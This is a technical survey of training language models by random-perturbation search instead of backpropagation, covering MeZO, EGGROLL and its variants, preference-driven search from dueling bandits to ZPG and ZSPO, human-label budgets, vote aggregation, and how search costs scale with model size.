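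Malladi and colleagues used random search to train a 350-million-parameter model on classification tasks, with either the usual smooth loss or accuracy as the objective. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right. On the sentiment task SST-2, the model scored 93.3% when trained on the smooth loss and 92.7% when trained on accuracy. On the topic task TREC, it scored 94.3% with the smooth loss but only 68.6% with accuracy, up from 32.0% before training. Random search can therefore improve a score that changes in steps, but it may do much better with a smooth substitute where one exists.

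### MeZO and the memory question

The noise has one value for each parameter, so storing it next to the model doubles the memory. MeZO, the optimiser of Malladi and colleagues, instead stores a seed, a number that starts a random number generator and always produces the same sequence. In each step, the computer generates the noise from the seed, adds it to the parameters in place, and runs the model to get a loss. It then generates the same noise again, subtracts it twice, and runs the model to get a second loss. It generates the noise a third time to restore the original parameters. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in the direction of the noise, and the computer generates the noise a fourth time to apply the update. In practice, it handles one weight matrix at a time, so it never holds all the noise at once and uses only an extra 0.86 gigabytes for a 66-billion-parameter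 model.

A finished training run can be reconstructed from the initial seed and one number per step, so a record of 20,000 steps on the 66-billion-parameter model takes up less than 0.1 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model can replay the run from this record without the training data.

MeZO used a single direction per step. On a 13-billion-parameter model, it scored within one percentage point of Adam or better on 7 of 11 tasks, but took 20,000 steps where Adam took 625. Each step took less GPU time, and on a 30-billion-parameter model Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO used half as much GPU time in total as Adam, though they caution that this depends heavily on the implementation. MeZO also worked only when they phrased each task as a text prompt, so that it resembled the next-word prediction the model had already learned.

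The best-known figure for MeZO, a memory saving of up to 12 times, dates from 2023 and needs some care. It compares MeZO with standard Adam training, and Malladi and colleagues left out gradient checkpointing, a common technique in which the forward pass stores the intermediate results of only some layers and the backward pass recomputes the rest. Newer comparisons include it:

- Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, calculated the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model. MeZO's advantage over backpropagation was about 2 times for texts of moderate length and 25 times for texts of 32,768 tokens. With checkpointing, the 25 fell to about 5 and the 2 stayed where it was.
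- Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, found that backpropagation with checkpointing used about as much memory as zeroth-order methods. It also reached up to 31.1% higher accuracy, converged up to 34.8% faster and needed up to 3.8 times less computation.

Differences in set-up explain most of the gap between these results. In the calculation by Katti and colleagues, the factor of 2 that remains after checkpointing arises because backpropagation stores a gradient for every weight. Panchal and colleagues mainly trained small adapters, a few extra weights attached to a frozen model, so there were very few gradients to store. The memory argument for search is therefore strongest for training all of a model's weights on long texts with little hardware. In one such case, Katti and colleagues measured 12.5 gigabytes for MeZO to train a 4-billion-parameter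 model, compared with 24 gigabytes for backpropagation without these memory-saving techniques to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Panchal and colleagues call the use of zeroth-order methods on differentiable models "misguided". Their experiments all used a differentiable loss, so they do not test search on a reward that lacks one. But policy gradients and DPO can also use checkpointing, so anyone who proposes search as a way to save memory in preference training should compare it with those methods with checkpointing turned on.

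### Thirty perturbed models at a time

MeZO's estimate comes from one direction, while ES averages over a population of perturbed models. According to Qiu and colleagues, ES work before 2025 used populations of 10,000 or more per update, on networks with at most a few million parameters. Applying that method to a model a thousand times larger seemed infeasible.

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. In their main experiments, they kept σ at 0.001 and α at 0.0005 across seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. An average of 30 random numbers, weighted by z-scores, typically has a size of about 0.18. Multiplying this by α shows that a single update shifts each parameter by roughly 0.00009, or about a tenth of the perturbation.

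Salimans and colleagues used mirrored pairs of perturbations, replaced rewards with their ranks so that outliers would not dominate, and shrank the weights slightly at every step. Qiu and colleagues left out these techniques, along with Adam, to find out what the basic algorithm could do alone. They also folded the 1/σ in the estimator into α, which changes only the meaning of α.

As in MeZO, the computer stores seeds instead of noise. It perturbs the model one layer at a time, evaluates it, and then subtracts the same noise, so the only extra memory it needs is for one layer's noise at a time. It also applies the final update layer by layer and seed by seed.

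Seeds also let many machines share the work while exchanging little data. In ordinary distributed training, machines exchange gradients, and at two bytes per parameter, a gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. In ES, a machine that has the other machines' seeds can regenerate their noise, so it needs only their scores. A population of 30 therefore requires 30 numbers per update, and each machine then computes the same new parameters. Salimans and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2017 and ran it on 1,440 processor cores, where a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. However, regenerating all the noise takes computation, which grows with both the population and the size of the model.

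### Low-rank noise

Large populations face a different obstacle, which is that they use graphics processors inefficiently. These chips are fast when they can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many inputs, as when one model answers a thousand prompts together. A thousand perturbed models have a thousand different versions of every weight, so the processor uses each number it fetches in only one multiplication and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Sarkar and colleagues explain that Qiu and colleagues avoided this by having each of their few perturbed models write hundreds of responses. That works, but it limits the method to small populations.

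EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, changes the shape of the noise instead. Most of a network's parameters sit in weight matrices. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws mn random numbers. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each having only r columns, and uses their product as the noise:

E = (1/√r) A Bᵀ.

The number r is the rank, and it is often 1. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving in speed comes from the way the perturbed layer acts on an input x:

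(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx).

The computationally heavy product Wx uses the original weights, which all the perturbed models share, so the processor can batch it across models. Each model adds its own small correction. At rank 1, Bᵀx is a single number that multiplies the single column A.

Each perturbation in EGGROLL has rank 1, but the update is a weighted sum of many perturbations, so it can have full rank once the population is at least as large as the matrix is wide. By contrast, when ES is run on LoRA adapters, a popular kind of low-rank add-on, the total change stays low-rank however large the population is.

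Sarkar and colleagues report that, for large populations of models with billions of parameters, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, at up to 91% of the speed of running the model on a batch of prompts without training it. On one GPU with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 responses in parallel, each from a different perturbed model, compared with 64 for GRPO. The model was recurrent, so its memory use did not grow with the length of the text, which left more room for a large population than a standard transformer would.

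### What low-rank noise does to the search

The derivation of the ES estimator assumed normal noise, for which the gradient of the log-density is proportional to the noise. The product of two thin random matrices does not have this property. Sarkar and colleagues use the normal formula anyway and prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/r, where r is the rank. Because this result describes what happens as the rank grows, it gives little assurance about the error at rank 1.

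Kaya and Hashemi showed in September 2026 that, at a fixed rank and noise width, EGGROLL's average update is a filtered version of the gradient of the blurred score. The filter weakens some components more than others, so it can change the step's direction as well as shorten it. In the worst case, the average update is not the gradient of any objective. They constructed an example with a two-by-two matrix in which the search starts next to an optimum and moves away from it at rank 1 but towards it at rank 2.

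The example requires σ = 1 and a score that oscillates sharply over that distance. If the score is a quadratic function of the weights, EGGROLL's average update is exactly right at any rank. For other smooth scores, the leading error due to low rank is proportional to σ²/r. The runs that trained language models on a reward used σ = 0.001. Kaya and Hashemi also compared EGGROLL's update with the backpropagated gradient in small blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the update was averaged over 8,192 directions, its cosine similarity to the gradient was at least 0.98, and the rank made little difference.

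Nor does low rank add much noise. When the score is approximately linear in the weights, the variance of an estimate from one direction is proportional to

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r.

The variance of ordinary ES has only the mn + 1 term. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the extra term at rank 1 increases the variance by 0.098%. The width of the noise mattered far more than its rank. In full training runs, raising the rank from 1 to 8 did not reproducibly increase reward, and it made each update 12% to 25% slower.

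EGGROLL's larger inefficiency is that it evaluates every perturbation together with its mirror image, which takes two evaluations per direction. The pairing cancels whatever the two have in common, such as an unusually hard batch of prompts. Kaya and Hashemi replaced the mirror image with a baseline, the average score of all the other perturbed models, so each direction needs only one evaluation. They call this version LOO-ROLL, for "leave one out".

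In the same training time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% with LOO-ROLL and 65.9% with EGGROLL. With equal numbers of evaluations, 13 of the 14 differences were too small to tell from chance, even though LOO-ROLL's updates had about half the squared error. LOO-ROLL did better in equal time because it made more updates. In one experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, it made about 523 in some 29 hours, while EGGROLL made about 200. Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's learning rate and noise width throughout, so they did not test whether the more accurate updates would have allowed larger steps.

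## Turning human comparisons into a direction for the search

Every method in the previous section needs a numerical score for each perturbed model, and people cannot give one. A person can pick the better of two responses to a prompt, but the search depends on which of two models is better across all prompts, and a single pick is very weak evidence of that. Researchers first worked on this problem for search engines and robots.

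### Dueling bandits

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to learn from its users' clicks. Clicks are a poor absolute measure, since people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But earlier work had shown that an engine can merge the results of two ranking functions into one list and infer from the clicks which function the user preferred. Yue and Joachims called learning from such contests the dueling bandits problem. (In a bandit problem, a learner has to find the best option by trying options out. Here it only sees which of two options won.)

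Dueling bandit gradient descent keeps a current set of parameters, w. For each query, it draws a random unit vector u and compares w with a challenger, w + δu. If the challenger wins, w moves a distance γ along u; otherwise, w stays the same.

Luck decides many of these duels, but over a long run challengers in good directions win more often than those in bad ones, so the moves add up to a step uphill. Yue and Joachims prove that the average move is proportional to the gradient of the challenger's chance of winning, averaged over a ball of radius δ. This is essentially the ES estimator with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

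They evaluate the learning process by its regret. For each duel, this is the share of users who would have preferred the best possible function to the ones shown, minus one half. Total regret over T duels grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the guaranteed average per duel falls as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many duels. The proof assumes that quality has a single peak as the parameters vary, which does not hold for neural networks. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to goals that change over time, again with T^(3/4) in the bound, but it still assumes convex losses.

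Yue and Joachims also tested the algorithm where their assumptions fail, using simulated users and a real web search dataset. The ranking function had 367 parameters, and each run used ten million comparisons. Final ranking quality was 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.612 for a conventional method that had relevance labels for individual documents. Updating after every comparison did as well as pooling 100 comparisons before each update (0.595). In the pooled runs, the best setting probed at a distance of 1 but moved only 0.01 per update. Two ranking functions are easier to tell apart when the probe is wide, and errors in the individual updates can cancel out when the steps are short.

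A search engine can realistically collect ten million comparisons from its users' clicks, but that is a very large number if somebody has to pay for each one.

### Evolving robot policies by preference

In robotics, people judged policies more directly. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against others. The robot uses these rankings to learn an estimate of how good a policy is, similar to later reward models. It then uses the estimate to build new candidate policies.

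Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used comparisons to drive an evolutionary search. Their "racing" algorithm compares sample runs of the candidate policies in pairs until it can select the best candidates with high probability. The search then generates new candidates from the ranking. Because preferences can be circular, there may be no single best policy, so the algorithm looks for the Smith set, the smallest group of policies that each beat every policy outside the group. It makes many comparisons in each generation to be confident in its selection, whereas dueling bandit gradient descent moves after a single comparison and relies on later ones to correct the move.

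### From votes to a difference in value

Zhang and Ying brought the idea to RLHF. Their algorithm, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), estimates how much better a perturbed policy is than the current one, using only votes. The value V(θ) of a policy is the average reward of its responses. For a language model, one update would go as follows:

1. The computer draws a random direction v of length one and creates a perturbed policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is the size of the perturbation.
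2. It samples N pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy.
3. M people compare the two responses in each pair. The share who prefer the perturbed policy's response is p.
4. The computer converts each p into a difference in reward and averages the N differences. The result, D̂, estimates V(θ + μv) − V(θ).
5. It updates the parameters: θ ← θ + α · (d/μ) · D̂ · v.

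Step 4 inverts the preference model to estimate the difference in reward from p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(r₁ − r₀), where σ is again the logistic function, so the difference is log(p / (1 − p)). If 600 of 1,000 people prefer the perturbed policy's response, its reward is about 0.41 higher. If all 1,000 prefer it, the formula gives infinity, so the algorithm first trims p to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1. In step 5, dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope, and multiplying by d compensates for a random direction capturing only a small part of the gradient.

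Asking M people about the same pair allows their votes to be converted into a reward difference before averaging over pairs. Counting votes over all pairs instead can favor the worse policy. Suppose that the perturbed policy's responses to four prompts differ in reward from the current policy's by +4, −1, −1 and −1. The perturbed policy is better by 0.25 on average. It wins 98% of the votes on the first prompt but only 27% on each of the others, or 45% overall, so counting votes would reject it.

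The method can also include the usual KL penalty. People cannot judge how far a policy has drifted from the original model, so the computer estimates each policy's drift from the probabilities of the sampled responses and subtracts the difference, multiplied by β, from D̂.

### The convergence bound

Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG's average squared gradient is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

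The quantity that this expression limits is ‖∇V‖², the squared length of the true gradient, at a randomly chosen step of the run. When it is close to zero, no small change to the parameters would improve the policy much. Training has then reached a flat place, which need not be the best policy. The symbols are:

- d, the number of parameters.
- H, the number of actions in an episode. For a language model this is the number of tokens in a response, or 1 if the whole response counts as a single action. Rewards lie between 0 and H.
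- T, the number of updates.
- N, the number of response pairs per update.
- M, the number of people who judge each pair.

Each term is a separate source of error. Hd/T is the usual error from searching in random directions, and it shrinks as training continues. The term with M comes from estimating the population's preference from a limited panel, and the term with N comes from estimating a policy's value from a limited number of responses. More updates do not reduce these last two errors.

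When d doubles, T must double, N must grow eightfold and M must grow sixteenfold to hold all three terms constant. The total number of judgements, T × M × N, therefore grows 256-fold. Zhang and Ying give the total as O(d⁸H³/ε⁵), up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the target for the squared gradient.

No one could meet this requirement for a language model, but the bound is a very loose upper limit. Zhang and Ying's experiments had d = 100 and H = 20, for which d⁸H³ is 8 × 10¹⁹ even before dividing by ε⁵, but the experiments used only a billion judgements. The theorem shows that votes can in principle lead a search to a stationary policy without a reward model, but it does not predict how many judgements the search will need.

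Standard theory for zeroth-order methods makes the perturbation size μ smaller as training gets longer. The proof shows that ZPG cannot do this, because the update multiplies any error in estimating people's preferences by d/μ, so the two policies have to stay different enough for people to notice.

### A billion simulated judgements

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares, about half of which held a random reward or penalty. An agent started in the centre and made 20 moves, each with a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy had one parameter for each of the four moves on each square. At each of 1,000 updates, a computer simulated 1,000 people voting on each of 1,000 pairs of runs, with no human judges involved.

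They used two models of how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model and a Weibull model, in which a preference depends partly on the order in which people see the options. ZBCPG is a variant of ZPG that perturbs only some of the parameters at a time. The average returns of the final policies were:

| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 judges per pair | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
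| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The margins of error are about 0.09, so under the Bradley–Terry model the advantage over PPO is small. Cutting the panel from 1,000 to 100 made performance fluctuate more during training but did little harm to the final policy, although the theory requires a panel on the order of H², or 400.

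It is hard to draw conclusions about language models from this. The random reversals break the assumption DPO relies on, and text generation has no such reversals. Zhang and Ying also trained PPO's reward model only once, on runs of a randomly initialised policy, whereas ZPG received new votes on its current policy throughout. Finally, the search covered only 100 parameters, which avoids most of the difficulty of searching over billions.

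### Rankings without errors

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) make a stronger assumption, that a ranking oracle can return the best k of m candidates in the correct order. Their algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, creates the candidates by perturbing the parameters in m random directions. For each pair whose order is known, it subtracts the loser's perturbation from the winner's, then moves the parameters along the average of these differences. If three candidates are ranked A, B, C, the differences are A − B, A − C and B − C, and their average gives A a weight of 2/3, B a weight of 0 and C a weight of −2/3. The result resembles an ES update with ranks in place of scores.

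The comparisons in a ranking are not all equally informative. Ranking all of ten candidates gives 45 pairwise comparisons. Picking the best of 100 gives 99, but they all involve the same winner, so one unlucky draw affects them all. In tests on mathematical functions with 100 variables, ranking all ten worked better than picking the best of 100.

The length of the gradient in ZO-RankSGD falls as √(d/T). Squaring this gives d/T, which matches the first term of ZPG's bound apart from H. ZO-RankSGD's bound has no terms with M and N because Tang and colleagues assume that the oracle always ranks the candidates by their true values. The gap between d/T and d⁸ thus comes largely from noisy votes on random samples. Tang and colleagues also tested rankings with errors and found the algorithm robust to them, but their theory does not cover such errors.

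The assumption is much easier to accept in their demonstration with human judges. They kept the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion fixed, searched only over the initial noise from which it builds an image, and ranked the resulting images themselves. After a few rounds, the images had more accurate hands and matched the prompts better. Each candidate produced one image, so a person could see everything there was to judge. But a candidate language model can produce a different response to each of countless prompts, and a person sees only a few of those responses. As Zhang and Ying point out, RLHF does not collect error-free rankings of whole policies.

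In simulated robot control, where a program ranked five episodes at a time by total reward, ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as a zeroth-order method that used the rewards themselves. So when the ranking is reliable, discarding the size of the differences in reward reduces performance little.

### When the preference model is unknown

ZPG requires the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning, to be known. *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement. Its algorithm, ZSPO, assumes only that the curve is smooth and rises with the difference in reward, that equal rewards give a probability of one half, and that swapping the two options swaps their probabilities. The last condition excludes the Weibull judges of the earlier experiments. In practice, showing the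 two options in random order would restore the symmetry.

Without the curve, nobody can work out how much better the perturbed policy is, so ZSPO estimates only which policy is better. The parameters move along v if the perturbed policy wins a majority of people's votes and along −v if it loses, so the step no longer depends on the margin of victory.

This causes the same problem as with the four prompts, where the policy with the higher average reward lost the vote. ZSPO addresses it by having people compare batches of D responses from each policy. Someone who read all four responses from each policy and judged them by their average reward would favour the better policy 56% of the time. But people cannot compare many responses at once, so D has to stay small. The error bound for ZSPO contains a term proportional to √(Hd)/D^(1/4), and neither longer training nor more voters will reduce it.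 The guarantee no longer holds if two policies are too similar for people to distinguish by comparing batches.

Zhang and Ying tested ZSPO on the grid with one run per batch and 100 simulated judges. When the judges followed the Bradley–Terry model, ZSPO did about as well as the best methods that assumed this model. When the judges followed a linear link function but the other methods still assumed a logistic one, PPO and DPO lost much of their performance. ZPG took longer than ZSPO but reached about the same return, because the wrong link function distorted only the length of its steps, not their direction. Search based on comparisons therefore seems fairly robust to mistakes about how people choose, at least on a problem of this size.

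### The label budget

The price of human judgement decides whether any of this is practical for a language model. Suppose that a perturbed model is better than the current one by 0.02 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A person who compares a response from each will then prefer the perturbed model's with a probability of σ(0.02), or about 0.505. After n comparisons, the observed share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For the half-point advantage to equal two standard errors,

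0.005 = 2 × 0.5/√n, so n = 40,000.

It would take 40,000 comparisons to be reasonably sure whether one random direction is good or bad, so 500 updates with 30 directions each would take 600 million. The responses of each model also vary in quality, which pushes the probability that people prefer the better model's response even closer to one half.

This calculation overstates how many comparisons are needed, because the search can make progress without establishing which way is better along any one direction. If the 40,000 comparisons were spread over 40,000 different directions, with one vote and one small step for each, about 20,200 steps would go the right way and 19,800 the wrong way, for a net gain of 400 steps. A search that used all its votes on one direction would have to take a single step 400 times as long to gain as much, and the slope it had measured would probably not hold over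 that distance. Yue and Joachims' result is consistent with this, since one comparison per update worked as well for them as 100. The wrong steps do some harm where the objective curves, so the steps have to be small.

Larger perturbations also help, because they make the difference in value larger. The number of comparisons needed to resolve a direction falls with the square of that difference, so a difference of 0.2 takes about 400 comparisons. But too much noise in the parameters ruins a language model, as the previous section described.

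A more realistic budget would have 30 perturbed models per update, as in the work of Qiu and colleagues, each answering 100 prompts. A person compares each response with the current model's response to the same prompt. Over 500 updates, this comes to

30 × 100 × 500 = 1,500,000 judgements.

Even this leaves each direction very uncertain. The share of wins from 100 votes has a standard error of five percentage points, ten times the half-point advantage in the example, so the majority would be right only about 54% of the time. Whether 500 such updates would noticeably improve a model is an open question, and they would take 25,000 hours of reading at one minute per judgement.

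RLHF uses far fewer labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main models with 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons, so the illustrative search would use 25 to 300 times as many. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, which it calls the largest and most representative multilingual, multi-turn preference dataset to date. That is less than a sixth of the comparisons the search would use.

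The search's labels would also be harder to reuse, because they compare responses from perturbed models that the computer discards after each update. A second run with different noise would need new labels. Training would have to stop 500 times to wait for 3,000 verdicts. A chat service could perhaps collect votes from its users during normal use, as a search engine collects clicks, but it would have to show them the output of randomly perturbed models.

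### Why the reward model returns

A reward model limits how many human judgments are needed, because it can score every further response without one. A policy gradient method that relied on a person to judge every sampled response would need as many judgments as the search in the example. Zhang and Ying note that online RLHF methods generally require many human queries.

They suggest two remedies for their own algorithms. The first reuses votes from earlier updates through momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The second replaces people with AI feedback, where a language model compares the responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* instead avoids new votes by checking how each perturbation changes the probabilities of stored response pairs.

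Using a language model as the judge makes 1.5 million comparisons affordable, but it weakens the case for skipping the reward model, because the judge is also a learned stand-in for human opinion, with errors that a search could exploit. Developers who use search at scale will therefore probably use the milder version of the proposal, in which a network supplies the score.

### Which score to use when people disagree

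All the methods so far assume that there is one true reward and that people differ from it only by noise. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues consider a population whose members want different things. They object that AI companies align their models to documents the companies write themselves, and argue that this is an organisational choice, not a technical necessity. Gradient training reinforces the choice because machines must exchange large amounts of data at every step. In EGGROLL, the low-rank method of Sarkar and colleagues, each participant needs to send back only one number. Many people could therefore train one model together, each contributing computing power, prompts and preferences.

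The simplest number to send is +1 if the participant prefers a response and −1 if not. Averaged over the population, these numbers score each response by how often it wins. This is the Borda count, which a standard reward model also follows when people disagree.

Suppose five people rank responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins every head-to-head contest. But the Borda count picks B, because B averages 70% of the vote across its two contests (40% against A and 100% against C), while A averages only 60%. Social choice theorists call this a violation of Condorcet consistency. The Borda count also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing C, which nobody ranks first, makes A the winner. In training, the available responses are the ones the model happens to sample, so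 the result could depend on chance.

Preferences can also be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A search that rewards whatever beats the model's usual answer could then move from A to C to B and back to A.

Lamerton and colleagues argue that training should aim for the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the responses that no other response, or mixture of responses, would beat in a majority vote on average. It always picks A in the five-person example and gives each response a probability of one third in a symmetrical circle. A language model suits this rule because it already assigns probabilities to responses.

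To reach the maximal lottery, they use the loss of Online Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as the score. IPO is a relative of DPO. It also looks at how much more likely each response has become since the start of training, and takes the difference h between the two log-ratios, that of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Where DPO rewards an ever larger gap, IPO sets a target:

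loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the target is 5. If everyone prefers the same response, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of 5. If 60% prefer it, the loss is lowest at a gap of (0.6 − 0.4) × 5 = 1, and if people are evenly split, at a gap of 0. "Online" means that the current version of the model writes the responses people compare, so those responses change as the model does.

This loss is smooth in the policy's parameters, and backpropagation could minimise it. The method uses search instead because it lets participants take part by sending a single number.

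Lamerton and colleagues compared the IPO score with a simple score of +1 or −1 in three controlled experiments, on circular preferences, on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and on convergence when the model has to produce whole sequences. The IPO score did better in all three. Every comparison used the same EGGROLL search, so the experiments support choosing the IPO score but don't show whether search optimises it better than a gradient would.

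## How many evaluations the search needs as models grow

Whether the score comes from votes, a reward model or the IPO loss, the search has to evaluate enough perturbed models to find a direction that improves it. MeZO trained models with up to 66 billion parameters using two evaluations per step. This contradicts classical theory, which implies that the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of parameters and would rule out search for any modern language model. The most likely explanation is that the theory is right about how noisy the estimates are but overestimates how much harm the noise does.

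### The classical objection

The two-point estimate multiplies a random direction ε by the slope along ε. That slope is typically about as large as the length of the true gradient. The direction has d entries of typical size one, so its squared length is about d. The squared length of the estimate is therefore about d times that of the gradient, and nearly all of it points sideways. Averaging over n directions cancels some of the excess. Malladi and colleagues give the result for a loss L, which training tries to lower:

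E‖ĝ‖² = ((d + n − 1) / n) · ‖∇L‖².

The excess length matters because the loss is curved. If no direction has curvature greater than ℓ, a step of size η changes the loss on average by at most

−η‖∇L‖² + ½ η² ℓ E‖ĝ‖².

The first term, the gain from moving downhill, is proportional to η, and the second, the penalty for overshooting, is proportional to η². An estimate whose squared length is d times too large therefore requires a step d times smaller. The largest safe step for the search is n/(d + n − 1) times that for gradient descent, and progress per step shrinks by the same factor.

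For a model with 13 billion parameters, the bound implies that a search using one direction per step needs 13 billion times as many steps as plain gradient descent. In the MeZO experiments on a model of this size, Adam took 625 steps, which would imply about 8 trillion for the search, but the search took 20,000. Adam differs from plain gradient descent, though that can hardly explain a 400-million-fold gap.

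In the classical analysis, a larger population does not solve the problem. With 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, the factor is still 233 million, and reducing it to 2 would take 7 billion directions per update. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) note in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that each evaluation also takes more computation in a larger model. If the number of directions and the computation per evaluation both grow in proportion to the parameter count d, the computation per update grows as d², so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much.

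*Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the same objection in geometric terms. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given useful direction, and a population of realistic size is far too small to change this. It concludes that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and proposes searching a small space built from descent directions instead.

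### Noise in parameters and noise in actions

Policy gradients also learn by random trial and error, but they randomize tokens instead of parameters. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) explains why policy gradients depend less on the number of parameters.

In the simplest case that Vemula and colleagues analyze, a learner receives a list of b numbers, s, and predicts a single number, θᵀs. It then sees only its squared error, not the right answer. It can learn by randomly perturbing all b entries of θ and observing the error. They prove that this method needs at most on the order of b²/ε⁴ rounds to reach an average regret of ε.

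The other way is to add a small random amount to the prediction. The error then indicates whether a higher or lower prediction would have been better. The chain rule turns this into an estimate of the gradient with respect to θ, because the derivative of the prediction with respect to θ is s. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, however large b is. With a thousand inputs, the two bounds differ by a factor of a million. Policy gradients use the same method in a language model, with backpropagation to compute the derivative.

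The advantage of perturbing actions shrinks as episodes get longer. For an episode of H actions, each described by p numbers, Vemula and colleagues derive these bounds on the number of samples needed to bring the average squared gradient down to ε:

- Noise in the parameters: d²/ε³
- Noise in the actions: p²H⁴/ε⁴

Leaving aside ε and the constants, parameter noise has the better bound when d is smaller than pH². For a robot with 10 motors and episodes of 1,000 steps, pH² is 10 million. That is far more than a few thousand parameters, where the bounds favor parameter noise, and far less than 7 billion, where they favor action noise. The experiments followed the same pattern. Action noise did better at classifying handwritten digits with a convolutional network, where each episode is a single guess, and parameter noise overtook it on simulated control tasks as the episodes grew longer.

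These are upper limits, and they assume an average reward that varies smoothly with the parameters. The actions are also continuous, such as motor forces, whereas a language model picks tokens, so the bounds don't show which kind of noise is better for a response of a given length. The right number to use in the bounds may also not be d. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites an analysis by Züge and colleagues in which perturbing weights can match or beat perturbing the outputs of individual neurons, depending on trial length and the task's effective dimension.

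### Why most of the noise may be harmless

Suppose a model has a billion parameters but the loss depends on only one of them, as L = ½θ₁². The search still perturbs all billion, and the squared length of its gradient estimate is still about a billion times too large. But almost all of that length lies along parameters that have no effect on the loss. The penalty for overshooting therefore comes from θ₁ alone, and is 3 times that of an exact gradient step with the same η. The classical bound gives a factor of a billion because it assumes that the loss could curve as sharply in every direction as in the sharpest one.

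Malladi and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Its effective rank, r, is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest of them. If all d directions curve equally, r equals d. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others have a curvature of one ten-millionth, the curvatures sum to 200 and the largest is 1, so r is 200.

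The theorem replaces d with r, so the slowdown compared with gradient descent is proportional to r/n, where n is again the number of directions per step. With r = 200 and one direction per step, the search would need a few hundred times as many steps as gradient descent, rather than billions of times as many. Under stronger conditions, Malladi and colleagues also bound the time to reach the lowest loss. The slowdown in that bound is proportional to r/n + 1, so adding directions brings almost no benefit once n is well above r.

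Moving perpendicular to the gradient does little damage where the loss is flat. This also answers the geometric objection, which rests on the fact, stated in *Hyper-ES*, that random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is the low effective rank, which Malladi and colleagues did not measure because doing so in a large model would have taken too much computation. They relied on earlier studies of other networks, which found a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones, and on work showing that fine-tuning can succeed in a subspace of fewer than 200 dimensions. Their own experiments support the assumption indirectly, because training only a small set of added parameters did not make the search much faster, although the classical bound predicts an enormous speed-up. More recently, Liang and colleagues found that a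 few directions account for most of the improvement in reward when ES fine-tunes a language model.

The low rank must also hold everywhere within the longest step the search could take from the current parameters. Malladi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the model has already been trained for many steps on an objective close to the new one. That assumption would explain why MeZO worked only with prompts.

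In *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024) found that MeZO without prompts performed considerably worse than gradient training and was unstable when batches were small. Their method regularly corrects the gradient estimates from small batches with an estimate from the full dataset. It raised test accuracy by up to 20% over MeZO but required storing extra copies of the parameters.

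For preference training, the theorem's most important condition is that the loss must be smooth, so it does not directly cover accuracy or a person's verdict on responses from greedy decoding. Sampling the tokens makes the average reward smooth, but it also makes evaluations noisier. The blurred score that ES optimises is smooth too, but Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that its curvature can be as high as 2/σ², or 2 million at the usual noise width of 0.001. In that worst case, the step sizes people use would be too large. This presumably does not happen in practice, but a guarantee would require evidence that the blurred score also has a low effective rank.

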